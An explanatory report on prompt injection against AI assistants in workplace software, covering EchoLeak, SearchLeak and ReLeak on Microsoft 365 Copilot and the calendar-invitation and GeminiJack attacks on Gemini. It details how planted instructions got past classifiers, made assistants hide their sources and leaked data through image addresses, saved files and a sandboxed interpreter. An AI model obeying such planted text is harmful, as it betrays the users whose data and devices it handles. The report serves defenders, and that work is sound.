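# Prompt injection in workplace software: how AI assistants in collaboration platforms are attacked and how vendors respond

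## What is prompt injection, and why does it matter more inside workplace software?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The attacker gets the model to follow instructions that the software's operator or user did not intend it to follow. This takes no password and little technical skill, because ordinary sentences can be enough if the model reads them.

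The attack does most damage where a model reads strangers' text and can also reach data worth stealing, as it often can in office software. Many organisations keep their mail, documents, chats, support tickets and customer records on SaaS ("software as a service") platforms, which the vendor runs on its own servers and customers use over the internet. Microsoft 365, Google Workspace, Slack and Jira are examples, and their vendors have added AI features to them. An assistant is an AI feature that answers questions from the user's own data. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, summarises email threads in Outlook and recaps conversations in Teams. An agent is an assistant that can also act through tools, for instance by sending mail, editing files or opening web addresses. Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that each addition that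 makes an agent more capable than a chatbot, such as memory or tools, also gives attackers another place to attack.

### How an assistant builds an answer

A language model has no built-in information about a particular company's invoices, so the software around it has to supply them. Microsoft says that when an employee types a request into Copilot, the software first searches for related material through Microsoft Graph, the gateway to an organisation's data in Microsoft 365. It uses an index to help work out what the employee wants. The material it finds can include emails, files, chats, meetings, web pages and attachments, and the software adds it to the request. Microsoft calls this grounding; the search itself is more generally called retrieval. The software can also add its own instructions to steer the answer. It then sends all of this to the model and checks the response before showing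 it to the employee.

A model's context is the text it receives when it produces an answer. That text may come from a dozen authors, but the model receives it as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything is "glued together" before it reaches the model.

Developers wrap each part of the context in tags that give its role, such as user message or tool output, and train models to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how strongly those tags influence the role a model assigns to text. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because the wording stayed the same, the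 classifier could learn only from the tags' effect on that activity. When they ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening, the style of the text outweighed its label. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% when the researchers removed every tag, and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as user text.

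That case study used a single model, gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion about roles was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. So the tags don't reliably prevent attacks. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says that inside the model there are no instructions and no data, "only ever 'next token'".

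Better tags would not fully solve the problem, because the same sentence can be an instruction in one context and content in another. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) gives the example of a document that asks the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. That request is content to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Work email is full of such sentences. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes a refund request which states that the department head has approved it. The truth of that statement matters, and an assistant that ignored all such statements would also ignore real approvals.

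### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions into the assistant's input box, for example to make it reveal the vendor's hidden instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in an email, a file or a web page that the assistant reads while working for somebody else. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, a 2026 paper on proactive agents, names three parties to a typical case: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The source's text directs the agent even though the source has no authority to do so. Microsoft calls the direct attack user prompt injection and the indirect one cross-prompt injection, usually shortened to XPIA, and Nakibly (2025) uses these names.

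In David C's example of an indirect attack, a recruiter's software tells a model to score job applications, and one candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate does not have an account on the recruiter's system and does not need one to attempt the attack.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection to the research literature. Until then, most work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model retrieves outside material, anyone who can write that material can try to steer the model. They distinguished passive delivery, in which the attacker leaves text where a search will find it, from active delivery, in which the attacker sends it, for example by email.

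Some of their tests used Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. The researchers hid instructions in parts of a page that the browser did not display. In one test, the chatbot then got a user posing as a journalist to give a name, and offered a link containing that name. The researchers also found that Bing Chat blocked some prompts when a user typed them but not when they were in a page. They also built a mock email assistant that could read messages, look up the address book and send mail, and showed that a message with planted instructions made it forward those instructions to the user's contacts.

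The mail assistant handled only prepared content and could not reach real systems, and the researchers showed examples without measuring how often the attacks worked. The results are therefore little guide to success rates, then or now, but they have held up well as a forecast of where problems would arise. The paper already named Microsoft 365 Copilot as a product that processed incoming messages automatically.

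### Whose permissions the assistant uses

A chatbot that can see only a public web page has little sensitive information to leak, but a workplace assistant has delegated permissions, which let it read whatever its user may read. Microsoft states that Copilot "accesses resources on behalf of the user" and that searches return only content the user already has permission to open, so an employee who cannot open the payroll folder cannot access it by asking Copilot.

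This rule keeps colleagues out of one another's files but does much less against planted instructions. If text in an outsider's email leads the assistant to fetch a contract that the employee may open, the access check allows the request. It compares the contract's permissions with the employee's account and does not consider who wrote the text that triggered the search.

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer powers gets it to use its powers on their behalf. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) classifies indirect injection as a confused deputy attack. David C goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable", arguing that engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but may never fully fix a language model.

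Microsoft presents the permission rule as a way to contain the damage, since the attacker can reach only what the user can. This is true, and it may reassure a new employee with three folders, but the attacker can still reach a great deal if the user is a finance director or the company has shared its folders carelessly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* carried the same caution, that a user's own files "could contain sensitive, proprietary or compliance information".

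David C describes a stricter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the company's systems. It couldn't compare the email with the company's own contract, which is the sort of job companies buy assistants to do.

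### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for whether an injection can lead to data theft. An agent is at risk if it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. An attacker can then put instructions in that content telling the agent to find private data and send it outside the organisation to a place the attacker controls. This last step is called exfiltration.

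A productivity suite combines private data, untrusted content and ways to send data out. Customers pay for its assistant because it can use their private data. Untrusted content arrives every hour because outsiders can email users. Data can leave when people send messages, share files or follow links, but also through actions that don't look like communication. For example, to display an image stored on an outside server, a program has to send that server a request containing the image's address, which can have private data written into it. Microsoft has partly addressed this by removing outbound channels it considers unnecessary from Copilot and requiring a person to start or approve actions such as sending an email.

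Links to other software widen all three parts of the trifecta at once. A connector lets an assistant read or act in another application, so an assistant in the mail program can also search the customer database, for example. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging people to mix tools from different makers. If one tool reads private files, another fetches public pages, and a third can send web requests, a user who installs all three has assembled the trifecta, even though no single vendor designed that combination.

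### One supplier's email

Suppose Ruth buys parts for a company that makes bicycles. Her AI assistant can search her mailbox and a shared drive where the purchasing team keeps quotes from competing suppliers. A maker of brake cables emails her about delivery dates. Below the dates, the email contains instructions in text too pale to notice. They tell any assistant that handles the message to look up the rival quotes and put the prices into the address of an image.

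Ruth does not open the email. Two days later she asks her assistant when the brake cables will arrive. Retrieval finds the supplier's message, as it should, and adds it to the context with her question and the vendor's instructions. The model may ignore the planted passage, since these systems do not behave the same way every time. If it follows the passage, it searches the drive with Ruth's permissions, finds the quotes, and writes an answer that contains the right delivery date and a reference to an image. Ruth's mail program then requests the image from the supplier's server, and that request includes the prices.

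| Question | Answer in Ruth's case |
|---|---|
| Who can write into the assistant's context? | Ruth, the vendor, anybody who emails her, and anybody whose text ends up on the shared drive |
| What can the assistant read? | Her whole mailbox and every file on the drive that she may open |
| Where can its output go? | To her screen, where images load from outside servers, and into any mail it sends |

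We can take the three parts away one at a time, starting with outside content. If the assistant reads only mail from inside the company, the planted passage can't reach it by email, but the assistant also can't answer Ruth's question about the supplier's delivery. The passage can still reach the assistant if a colleague saves the supplier's message to the shared drive, where the assistant treats it as company material. Chang and colleagues point out more generally that content from a trusted source can still carry an attack.

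If instead the assistant can read only the supplier's email, it may still follow the instructions in the passage, but it has no quotes to leak. It can still tell Ruth the delivery date, but it can't answer questions that require comparing documents.

The third possibility is to block the routes by which data can leave, so that the assistant cannot load outside images, offer outside links or send email. The model may still follow the instructions in the passage and retrieve the prices, but they reach only Ruth's screen. She gives up fairly little, which probably explains why, as Willison reports, vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the particular route that the researchers used. Finding every route is harder, and Willison describes the ways a tool might leak data as "almost limitless".

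None of these removals guarantees that Ruth's assistant will summarize the email accurately. Chang and colleagues describe an injected line that makes an assistant report an invoice total of $50 when the invoice shows $500. This attack doesn't require access to secret files or a way to send data out, only a reader who trusts the summary. The trifecta is a test for data theft, so an assistant that passes it can still mislead its user.

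### Zero-click, CVE and other terms in vulnerability reports

Ruth didn't click on anything, so a security firm would probably call the attack on her "zero-click." Strictly, the term means that the victim does nothing at all. Writers on AI assistants use it more loosely, for attacks in which the victim does nothing unusual. A one-click attack requires the victim to open one link.

Some accounts of EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, use "zero-click" loosely. Abdullahi (2025), in *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, explained the term as meaning that users "don't need to take any action". SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) said more accurately that they need not open the email or click. The discoverers' write-up, hosted by Cato Networks (2025), describes Copilot as retrieving content relevant to the user's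 queries, so somebody has to make a query. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that the attack depends on the user later asking an innocuous question that brings up the malicious email. The difference is small for the victim, since people use the assistant by asking it questions, but it matters for judging risk because the email has no effect if no question ever retrieves it.

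Such reports often cite a CVE, which is a public identifier for one security flaw (EchoLeak's is CVE-2025-32711), and a CVSS score, which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. A high score does not mean that anyone has used the flaw against a real victim.

Repairs also work differently on a SaaS platform than on a laptop. Because the vendor runs the software, it can make a server-side fix, a change on its own machines that customers don't have to install. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak this way in May 2025, as *EchoLeak* (2025) recounts, and published its advisory on 11 June. But a server-side fix gives customers no patch to examine, so they depend largely on the vendor and outside researchers to learn what the flaw was and whether the repair holds.

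## How did a single email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data?

EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Copilot, worked much like the supplier's email in Ruth's case. Copilot retrieved an outsider's message, followed the instructions in it, and leaked private information through the address of an image. EchoLeak got past four of the safeguards Microsoft had put along this path. Varonis, a data security company, described another attack on the same product, SearchLeak, in June 2026, and the team that had found EchoLeak described three more, under the name ReLeak, in December 2026.

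Security researchers call each of these attacks a chain because it combines several weaknesses and would fail if any one were missing. Microsoft has fixed all five.

### An email that looked like office mail

Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Only employees can use the target company's Copilot, and the attacker has no account there. The attacker can only send an employee an email, which can come from any address.

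The email first had to get past Microsoft's classifiers, programs trained to sort text into categories, which check for planted instructions before the text reaches the model. The case study *EchoLeak* notes that a message openly ordering Copilot to ignore its previous instructions would have set off the classifiers. Aim Labs got its email past them by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the employee who received it.

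This weakness is hard to fix through training. Aim Labs points out that a good classifier needs large collections of real attacks, which are scarce, and that attackers can vary the topic, tone and language almost without limit. A much stricter filter would also block many ordinary requests in office mail.

### How Copilot came to retrieve it

The next task was to get Copilot to retrieve the email. Aim Labs did not know how Copilot's search worked, so it assumed a common design. In that design, a program called an embedding model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. Texts on similar subjects have points close together. The model also turns the employee's question into a point, and the search returns the texts whose points are nearest to it.

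A short email takes up one point, so only questions close to its subject will retrieve it. An attacker who knew what the employee was working on could write about that subject, but Aim Labs expected that this would not work often. To cover more of the space, it considered sending many emails on different subjects or one very long email. Search software usually cuts long texts into chunks and gives each chunk its own point, so one long email can take up many points. Aim Labs calls both methods "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved text.

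Aim Labs chose the long email and divided it into sections on subjects employees often ask about, such as leave of absence and onboarding new staff, with the same instructions in each. In its tests, Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics. Aim Labs doesn't say how often this happened.

The team also found, in tests on one of OpenAI's embedding models, that small spelling changes could move a passage's point farther than the distance between the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". A language model would probably still understand the misspelled text, so an attacker could in theory scatter copies of one instruction all over the space. To place them well, the attacker would need to know which embedding model Microsoft used. Aim Labs didn't know, but the plain headings worked without any inside knowledge of Microsoft's search.

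### LLM scope violation

Once Copilot retrieved the email, the instructions in it told the reader to pick out the most sensitive information in the whole context. Aim Labs calls this step an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Anything in the context was exposed, including the earlier conversation and whatever Copilot had fetched from mail, files and Teams chats.

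A scope violation is close to the confused deputy problem, but Aim Labs argues that a separate name can help engineers develop specific defences. It compares the term to "stack overflow", which names one kind of buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Naming that kind helped engineers develop the stack canary, a known value placed in memory that reveals an attack if it is altered. Likewise, "indirect prompt injection" is a general term, and "scope violation" covers the cases in which planted instructions direct the assistant to data outside the message they came in. A guard could check for attempts to access such data even when the wording seems harmless.

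The idea is sensible, but it is harder to apply than the comparison with a stack canary suggests, because a program only has to check whether the canary has changed. A customer who writes "please check this invoice against the contract we signed in March" is also directing the reader to data outside the email, and the company probably wants its assistant to help with that. A guard would have to distinguish this request from an attacker's, so much of the original difficulty remains. Aim Labs also had a commercial interest in the idea, since it had developed guardrails against scope violations and recommended them in the same article.

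### Getting the data into an image address

The model had now found the secret, but the attacker did not have it yet. According to the case study, Copilot could not send email on its own at the time, so the attacker needed another feature that could send the assistant's output to an outside server.

The simplest way to get the data out is to put it in the address of a link to the attacker's server. The server normally records the full address when somebody requests it, so the attacker can read the data in its log, even if no page exists at that address.

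Microsoft had foreseen this, and Copilot's software removed links to outside sites from an answer before the employee could click on them. But it recognised only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the simple notation that chatbots use for formatting, and did not remove links written in a less common way. This gap gave Aim Labs a working attack, but the employee still had to click the link.

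With an image, the attack did not need a click, because browsers load images automatically. Markdown's syntax for images is nearly the same as for links, so the same gap existed for images.

EchoLeak's method of stealing data was not new. Willison called it "an extended variant" of attacks that people had already found in a dozen products. Aim Labs presented it as the first practical attack on an application of this kind that criminals could use. These descriptions are largely compatible. Aim Labs says that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could extract only a narrow range of data, and that EchoLeak had neither limit. An attacker could now use the known method from outside, by sending an unsolicited email, against one of the most widely used office products.

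### Content security policy and the Teams address

Ruth's mail program, in the earlier example, loaded images from any server, but Microsoft had restricted Copilot's web page with a content security policy, a set of rules that a website sends to the browser along with a page. The policy lists the domains from which the browser may load images, and it can also restrict other content, such as scripts. If a page contains an image from an unlisted domain, the browser doesn't request it, so the attacker's server receives nothing. The browser applies this rule regardless of what the model writes or how the attacker words the email, which makes the policy a much firmer barrier than a classifier.

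This protection is limited because the browser checks only the domain it is about to contact and cannot check what the server there will do next. Microsoft's list for images had about thirty entries, mostly its own services, such as SharePoint, Teams and Bing. Aim Labs searched the permitted domains for a service that would fetch a second address if it was included in the first. Many services do this for good reasons. For example, a chat program has to visit a linked page before it can show a preview. Engineers call it server-side request forgery when an attacker uses such a feature to make a server send a request of the attacker's choosing.

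Aim Labs first found a suitable feature in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site, and few people would accept one from a stranger. A Teams address worked without an invitation. So the image in Copilot's answer pointed to a Teams address that contained a second address, on the attacker's server, with the stolen data written into it. Teams was on the browser's list of allowed sites, so the browser sent the request, and the Teams service then contacted the attacker's server.

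Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, which was another safeguard because it might have led the employee to the strange email. But the planted instructions told the reader not to mention the email, citing compliance, and Copilot left it out. According to the case study, the employee would have seen nothing more alarming than a broken image.

### How well established EchoLeak is

INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reproduces the official record in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which gives EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Aim Labs says that customers' administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack, and that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

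Almost all the technical details come from Aim Labs. The case study, by two researchers at George Washington University, orders and analyses the steps of the attack but takes them from Aim Labs' article. Outsiders could not easily check those steps once the article came out, because Microsoft had already changed its servers. Microsoft accepted the report, assigned the flaw an identifier and fixed it, so there is little doubt that the flaw was real, but it is much less clear how reliably the attack worked.

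The case study mentions that Microsoft made Copilot strip embedded images and the less common form of link from incoming outside content, and that it reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain situations. Neither change would stop the model from following planted instructions that did reach it. They also don't deal with other services on the image list, such as Bing, that might fetch an address on request.

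### SearchLeak: a link that asked the question itself

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack chain that starts with a link instead of an email's text. It targeted Copilot Enterprise Search, a page where employees search their company's mail, calendars and files. Like many search pages, it accepted search terms as part of its web address. When an employee opened such an address, Copilot immediately ran the terms as a prompt. An attacker could therefore put a prompt in a link and have it run under the account of whoever clicked. Varonis calls this parameter-to-prompt injection, since a parameter is the part of an address that passes a value to a page.

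The attacker could send the link by email, in Teams or over WhatsApp. It led to a genuine Microsoft domain, so tools that check links for fraud were unlikely to block it, and even a cautious employee had little reason to distrust it.

SearchLeak combines features of direct and indirect injection. An outsider wrote the instructions, but they arrived in the place reserved for the employee's own request. A defence that marks emails and files as untrusted would have missed them, because the model received them as if the employee had typed them. It would be better to fix the page itself, which could, for example, fill in the search box and wait for the employee to press the button.

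Varonis had already found the same weakness in Copilot Personal, the consumer version. In January 2026 it disclosed Reprompt, an attack on that product that also began with a prompt hidden in a link. Its researchers write that they were surprised that the technique worked again in the enterprise product, where they expected stronger guardrails.

The second weakness in the chain was a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Copilot's answers might contain HTML, the code that browsers turn into web pages, including code that loads an image. Microsoft therefore wrapped each finished answer in a format that makes the browser show such code as plain text. But Copilot displays an answer piece by piece while the model is still writing it, so the browser briefly treated the image code as real code and sent a request containing the data before the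 wrapping was applied.

SearchLeak still had to get past the content security policy, and it used Bing to do so, as EchoLeak had used Teams. Bing can search for pictures similar to one at a web address the user supplies, and its servers download that picture to analyse it. Because Bing was on the list of permitted domains, the browser sent the request, and Bing then contacted the attacker's server with the stolen text in the address.

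In Varonis' published demonstration, the prompt made Copilot find an email and copy its subject line into the image address. Many services put one-time login codes in their subject lines, and the sample in Varonis' article shows such a code arriving in the attacker's log. Varonis also lists salary data, acquisition plans and meeting notes as at risk, because the employee's permissions let Copilot search them, but the published example doesn't show any of these being leaked.

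### Why SearchLeak's severity scores differ

Microsoft's notice of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) "Critical" but gives it a score of only 6.5. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026).

The scores may differ only because the scorers counted a single click differently. Microsoft rated the attack as simple, requiring no account but some action by the user, and rated the exposure of confidential data as high. If the user action is removed and everything else stays the same, the scoring formula gives exactly 7.5. An organisation that ranks its repairs by score alone would put SearchLeak well below EchoLeak, though both gave an outsider a way into an employee's mail.

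According to the notice, Microsoft had already fully mitigated the flaw, customers did not need to take any action, and nobody had exploited it. The notice describes the problem in one sentence, as a failure to neutralise special elements in a command, and does not mention Bing.

### ReLeak: three more exits

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three zero-click attack chains against Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, formerly Aim Labs. The networking and security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. The team that found EchoLeak was therefore testing Copilot again, more than a year after Microsoft fixed that flaw.

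All three chains begin as EchoLeak did, with an unread email that Copilot retrieves when the employee asks an ordinary question. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) stresses that the employee neither opens the message nor approves any permission. Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) reports that Microsoft's filter against planted instructions stopped none of the three. The chains differ in how they get the data out.

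The first chain, CVE-2026-124115, used an image again. Copilot wrote confidential data into an image address, the employee's browser loaded the image, and Bing passed the data on to the attacker's server. The chain started with an email, as EchoLeak did, and sent the data out through Bing, as SearchLeak did. SearchLeak could not work without the prompt in the link, as Varonis had written of its own chain, but ReLeak showed that an unread email could replace that link, so the attacker did not need the employee to click.

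The second, CVE-2026-124132, used a file. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them to the employee's storage in OneDrive or SharePoint. The planted instructions made it save a document containing a link with confidential data in its address. Microsoft's servers contacted that address while processing the stored file in the background. Antipov (2026), in the Russian report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email"), adds that this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document.

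This exit avoids the defences described so far. A content security policy restricts what a browser loads, and this exit doesn't use a browser. Cleaning up Copilot's answer on the screen would not help either, because the data is in the file. The data could still leak a few minutes after an employee had watched the whole conversation closely and shut the laptop.

The third chain, CVE-2026-78501, used Copilot's code interpreter, which lets the model write and run small Python programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and Microsoft states in its documentation that no network traffic can enter or leave it. Cato's researchers bypassed this restriction and had a program send confidential data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Antipov reports a severity score of 8.6, raised from 7.4.

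Of the three, this one should perhaps worry customers most, because a company deciding whether to allow the code interpreter could reasonably have relied on the written promise of isolation and had no practical way to test it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) makes the same point for developers, noting that a documented block on outgoing traffic failed. Agents that companies build in Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw extended to them.

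Cato's researchers directed AI agents to find the weaknesses. The agents drew up test scenarios and analysed Copilot's refusals to adjust their next attempts. Researchers or attackers who automate the search this way can repeat it after each repair with fairly little effort.

### What is known about the repairs and victims

Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the file route on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November, all on its own servers. When Faisal's article appeared on 5 December, two of the three public CVE records were still marked "reserved", meaning the number had been set aside but the entry had not been published. Antipov could not confirm severity scores for the Bing and file chains.

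The introduction to Faisal's article says Microsoft stated that no customers were affected. The body of the article, like Antipov's article, instead attributes a weaker statement to Cato, that it knows of no affected customers or real attacks. A firm denial from Microsoft would be stronger evidence, because Microsoft runs the servers and could in principle search its records for such requests, while Cato sees only what its own researchers and clients encounter.

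Cato judges that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells products meant to fill this gap, and five successful attack chains don't show how many attempts Microsoft's defences stopped. Still, the criticism seems fair on one point, because the same team sent the same kind of email through the same kind of filter more than a year later. The number of ways to get data out is growing for a different reason, which Antipov connects to Copilot's new abilities as an agent. Both the file route and the interpreter route depended on Copilot doing more than answering questions.

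### Was the Bing route the same weakness twice?

Microsoft declared SearchLeak fully mitigated on 4 June 2026. Nearly eight weeks later at the earliest, Cato reported that data could leave Copilot through Bing, and Microsoft closed that route only on 15 November. The June fix may therefore have left the Bing part of the chain open.

Microsoft may have blocked SearchLeak without changing Bing. The attack needed all three of its weaknesses, so Microsoft could have stopped it by changing how the search page handled links or by cleaning the answer earlier. The wording of its notice, about special elements in a command, fits that sort of repair slightly better than a change to Bing. But Microsoft may instead have closed the picture-search feature that Varonis used, and Cato may then have found another Bing feature that fetched addresses. It is also possible that a later update undid the repair.

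The published accounts do not establish which of the three explanations is correct. Antipov calls the channel analogous to SearchLeak's, which is consistent with all three. The separate CVE numbers are weak evidence, because the instructions were delivered differently in the two chains, and that alone could justify a new number. Microsoft could answer the question by stating what it changed in June and in November.

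Either way, the underlying problem was older than both reports. The list of permitted image domains that Aim Labs published with EchoLeak in 2025 already included Bing, and EchoLeak had shown that a permitted domain could leak data if it fetched addresses for others. In June 2026, Varonis advised security teams to treat every permitted domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible way for data to leak. Closing the Teams address in 2025 dealt with one such service, but preventing the later Bing attacks would have meant checking what every other service on the list did with the requests it received.

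| Chain | Identifier and severity score | How the instructions got in | How the data got out | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | CVE-2025-32711, 9.3 | Email that Copilot retrieved | Image address, fetched through Teams | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | CVE-2026-42824, 6.5 (Microsoft) or 7.5 (US database) | Prompt inside a link that the employee clicked | Image address, fetched through Bing | By 4 June 2026 |
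| ReLeak, image | CVE-2026-124115, no confirmed score | Email that Copilot retrieved | Image address, fetched through Bing | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, generated file | CVE-2026-124132, no confirmed score | Email that Copilot retrieved | Link in a saved document, contacted by Microsoft's servers | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code interpreter | CVE-2026-78501, 8.6 | Email that Copilot retrieved | Direct connection from the sandbox | 17 September 2026 |

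## What can a calendar invitation or a shared file do to Gemini in Google Workspace?

Gemini is the assistant built into Google Workspace, Google's office suite, which includes Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs and Drive. An outsider can get text to Gemini by emailing an employee, as in the attacks on Copilot, or by sending a meeting invitation or sharing a file. Researchers published four sets of such attacks between August 2025 and June 2026, and Google changed its software in response to each. Some of the attacks leaked data, much as EchoLeak did. Others made Gemini take actions, and in one case it opened the windows of an apartment.

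### Who can write to a calendar

A stranger can write the text of a meeting invitation, and the recipient's calendar may add it automatically. Under the "From everyone" setting, described in Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar*, every invitation sent to a person's own address appears in their calendar.

A stricter setting does this only for known senders, but that category is broad. Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) defined known senders as anyone in the user's company or contacts, or anyone the user had interacted with before. The brake-cable supplier in the earlier example would qualify once Ruth had answered one of its emails.

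Sources disagree about which setting is the default. Note's *New admin controls for adding*, which summarises a change Google began rolling out on 14 August 2026, says it is "From everyone". Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated in September, says Google automatically adds events only from senders the user has dealt with before. The default probably varies between accounts, and organisations can choose their own. Brown University's *Google calendaring with outside collaborators* warns that going back to the open setting lets scammers add fake events directly to the calendar. Until August, employees could override the default their administrators set, but administrators can now limit employees' options.

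Companies' email defences also leave calendars partly exposed. TechSpot's *PSA* explains that an invitation can reach the calendar even when the spam filter catches the accompanying email. The event then stays there until somebody deletes it. An attacker also has less need to guess what the employee will ask about, a problem that EchoLeak had to work around. An event has a date, so any question about that day or week is likely to bring it up.

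### The 2025 invitation study

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested what an attacker could do this way. They planted instructions in the titles of calendar events, and in some tests in email subject lines, and sent them to their own accounts. The attacker needed the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation. The researchers expected most people to keep the default setting, and noted Google's warning that the stricter one may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from using it.

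In Gemini, a main model called the orchestrator plans each task and hands parts of it to agents for particular services. When the user asks "what are my next events?", the orchestrator starts the Calendar agent, which fetches the events and returns their titles. The planted instructions come back with the titles and enter the conversation.

Google had foreseen some of the danger, so only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent kept its working context private. But the orchestrator had to read the Calendar agent's output to answer the user's question, so it also read the attacker's event title. The researchers wrote instructions that took effect only when the user next said something ordinary, such as "thanks". The orchestrator then started a different agent as if the user had asked for it. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had published this technique earlier as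 "delayed tool invocation".

The researchers called these "1/2-click" attacks, because the victim has to ask about meetings or emails but does so several times a day anyway. They rated the risk of 14 scenarios:

| Risk rating | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user through Zoom; opening the windows; leaking emails; a worm that mails itself to the victim's contacts |
| Very high | Leaking meetings; phishing for passwords or card details |
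| High | Making the assistant speak abusively; turning on the boiler; switching the lights; finding the user's location |
| Medium | Spam; deleting or adding calendar events; downloading a file to the phone |
| Low | Disinformation |

Most of these attacks go beyond leaking data. In one test, Google Assistant read out abuse and a false medical diagnosis instead of the user's schedule. In others, Gemini deleted an event, turned on a boiler, or opened a Zoom meeting on the phone and began streaming video. The attacks that opened other apps, including the data leaks, worked only on Android phones. In the leaks, the phone's browser opened a web address containing the titles of six meetings or the subject of an email.

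Although the paper says it demonstrates all 14, it relies on Rehberger's earlier work for disinformation, and it argues that a worm would be possible but does not build one.

The researchers rated the risks by adapting a standard from the car industry. They scored each scenario's impact on money, daily operations, safety and privacy, and took the highest of the four scores. For likelihood, they averaged six factors, such as how much equipment and expertise the attacker needs and how much the victim has to do. They concluded that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk. By the ratings above, it is ten out of 14, or 71%. The difference seems to arise because the paper's table lists the Zoom attack twice, once for invitations and once for email.

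A more serious limitation is that none of the six factors measures how often Gemini obeyed the instructions. A "very likely" rating therefore means only that an attack is easy to attempt. The study also assumed that the victim was a private individual with a Gmail account and a connected home. For an office, the leaked emails and the video are a greater risk than the boiler, since employees carry their phones into meetings.

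The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement of 26 June, which the paper reprints, Google said it had required users to approve potentially risky operations, improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier for planted instructions. It said it had also rerun the original prompts, with many variations, to check the fixes. Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video.

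### GeminiJack: an ordinary search in Gemini Enterprise

Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of AI tools for companies, includes a feature that searches several of a company's data sources at once. Noma Security found a flaw in Gemini Enterprise in June 2025 and described it that December under the name GeminiJack. The flaw also affected Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud product that companies use to build their own search tools.

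Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* explains that the customer's administrators choose in advance which sources the search may use, and that the system then has standing access to them for every employee's queries. The attack depended on this choice. If the sources include Gmail, Calendar or Docs, an outsider can add to the searchable material by sending an email, an invitation or a shared document.

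The employee then only had to run an ordinary search. Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* gives the example "show me our budgets". Gemini retrieved the attacker's document along with the company's own files, then followed the attacker's instructions to run another search and send the results out through an image address, as EchoLeak had done.

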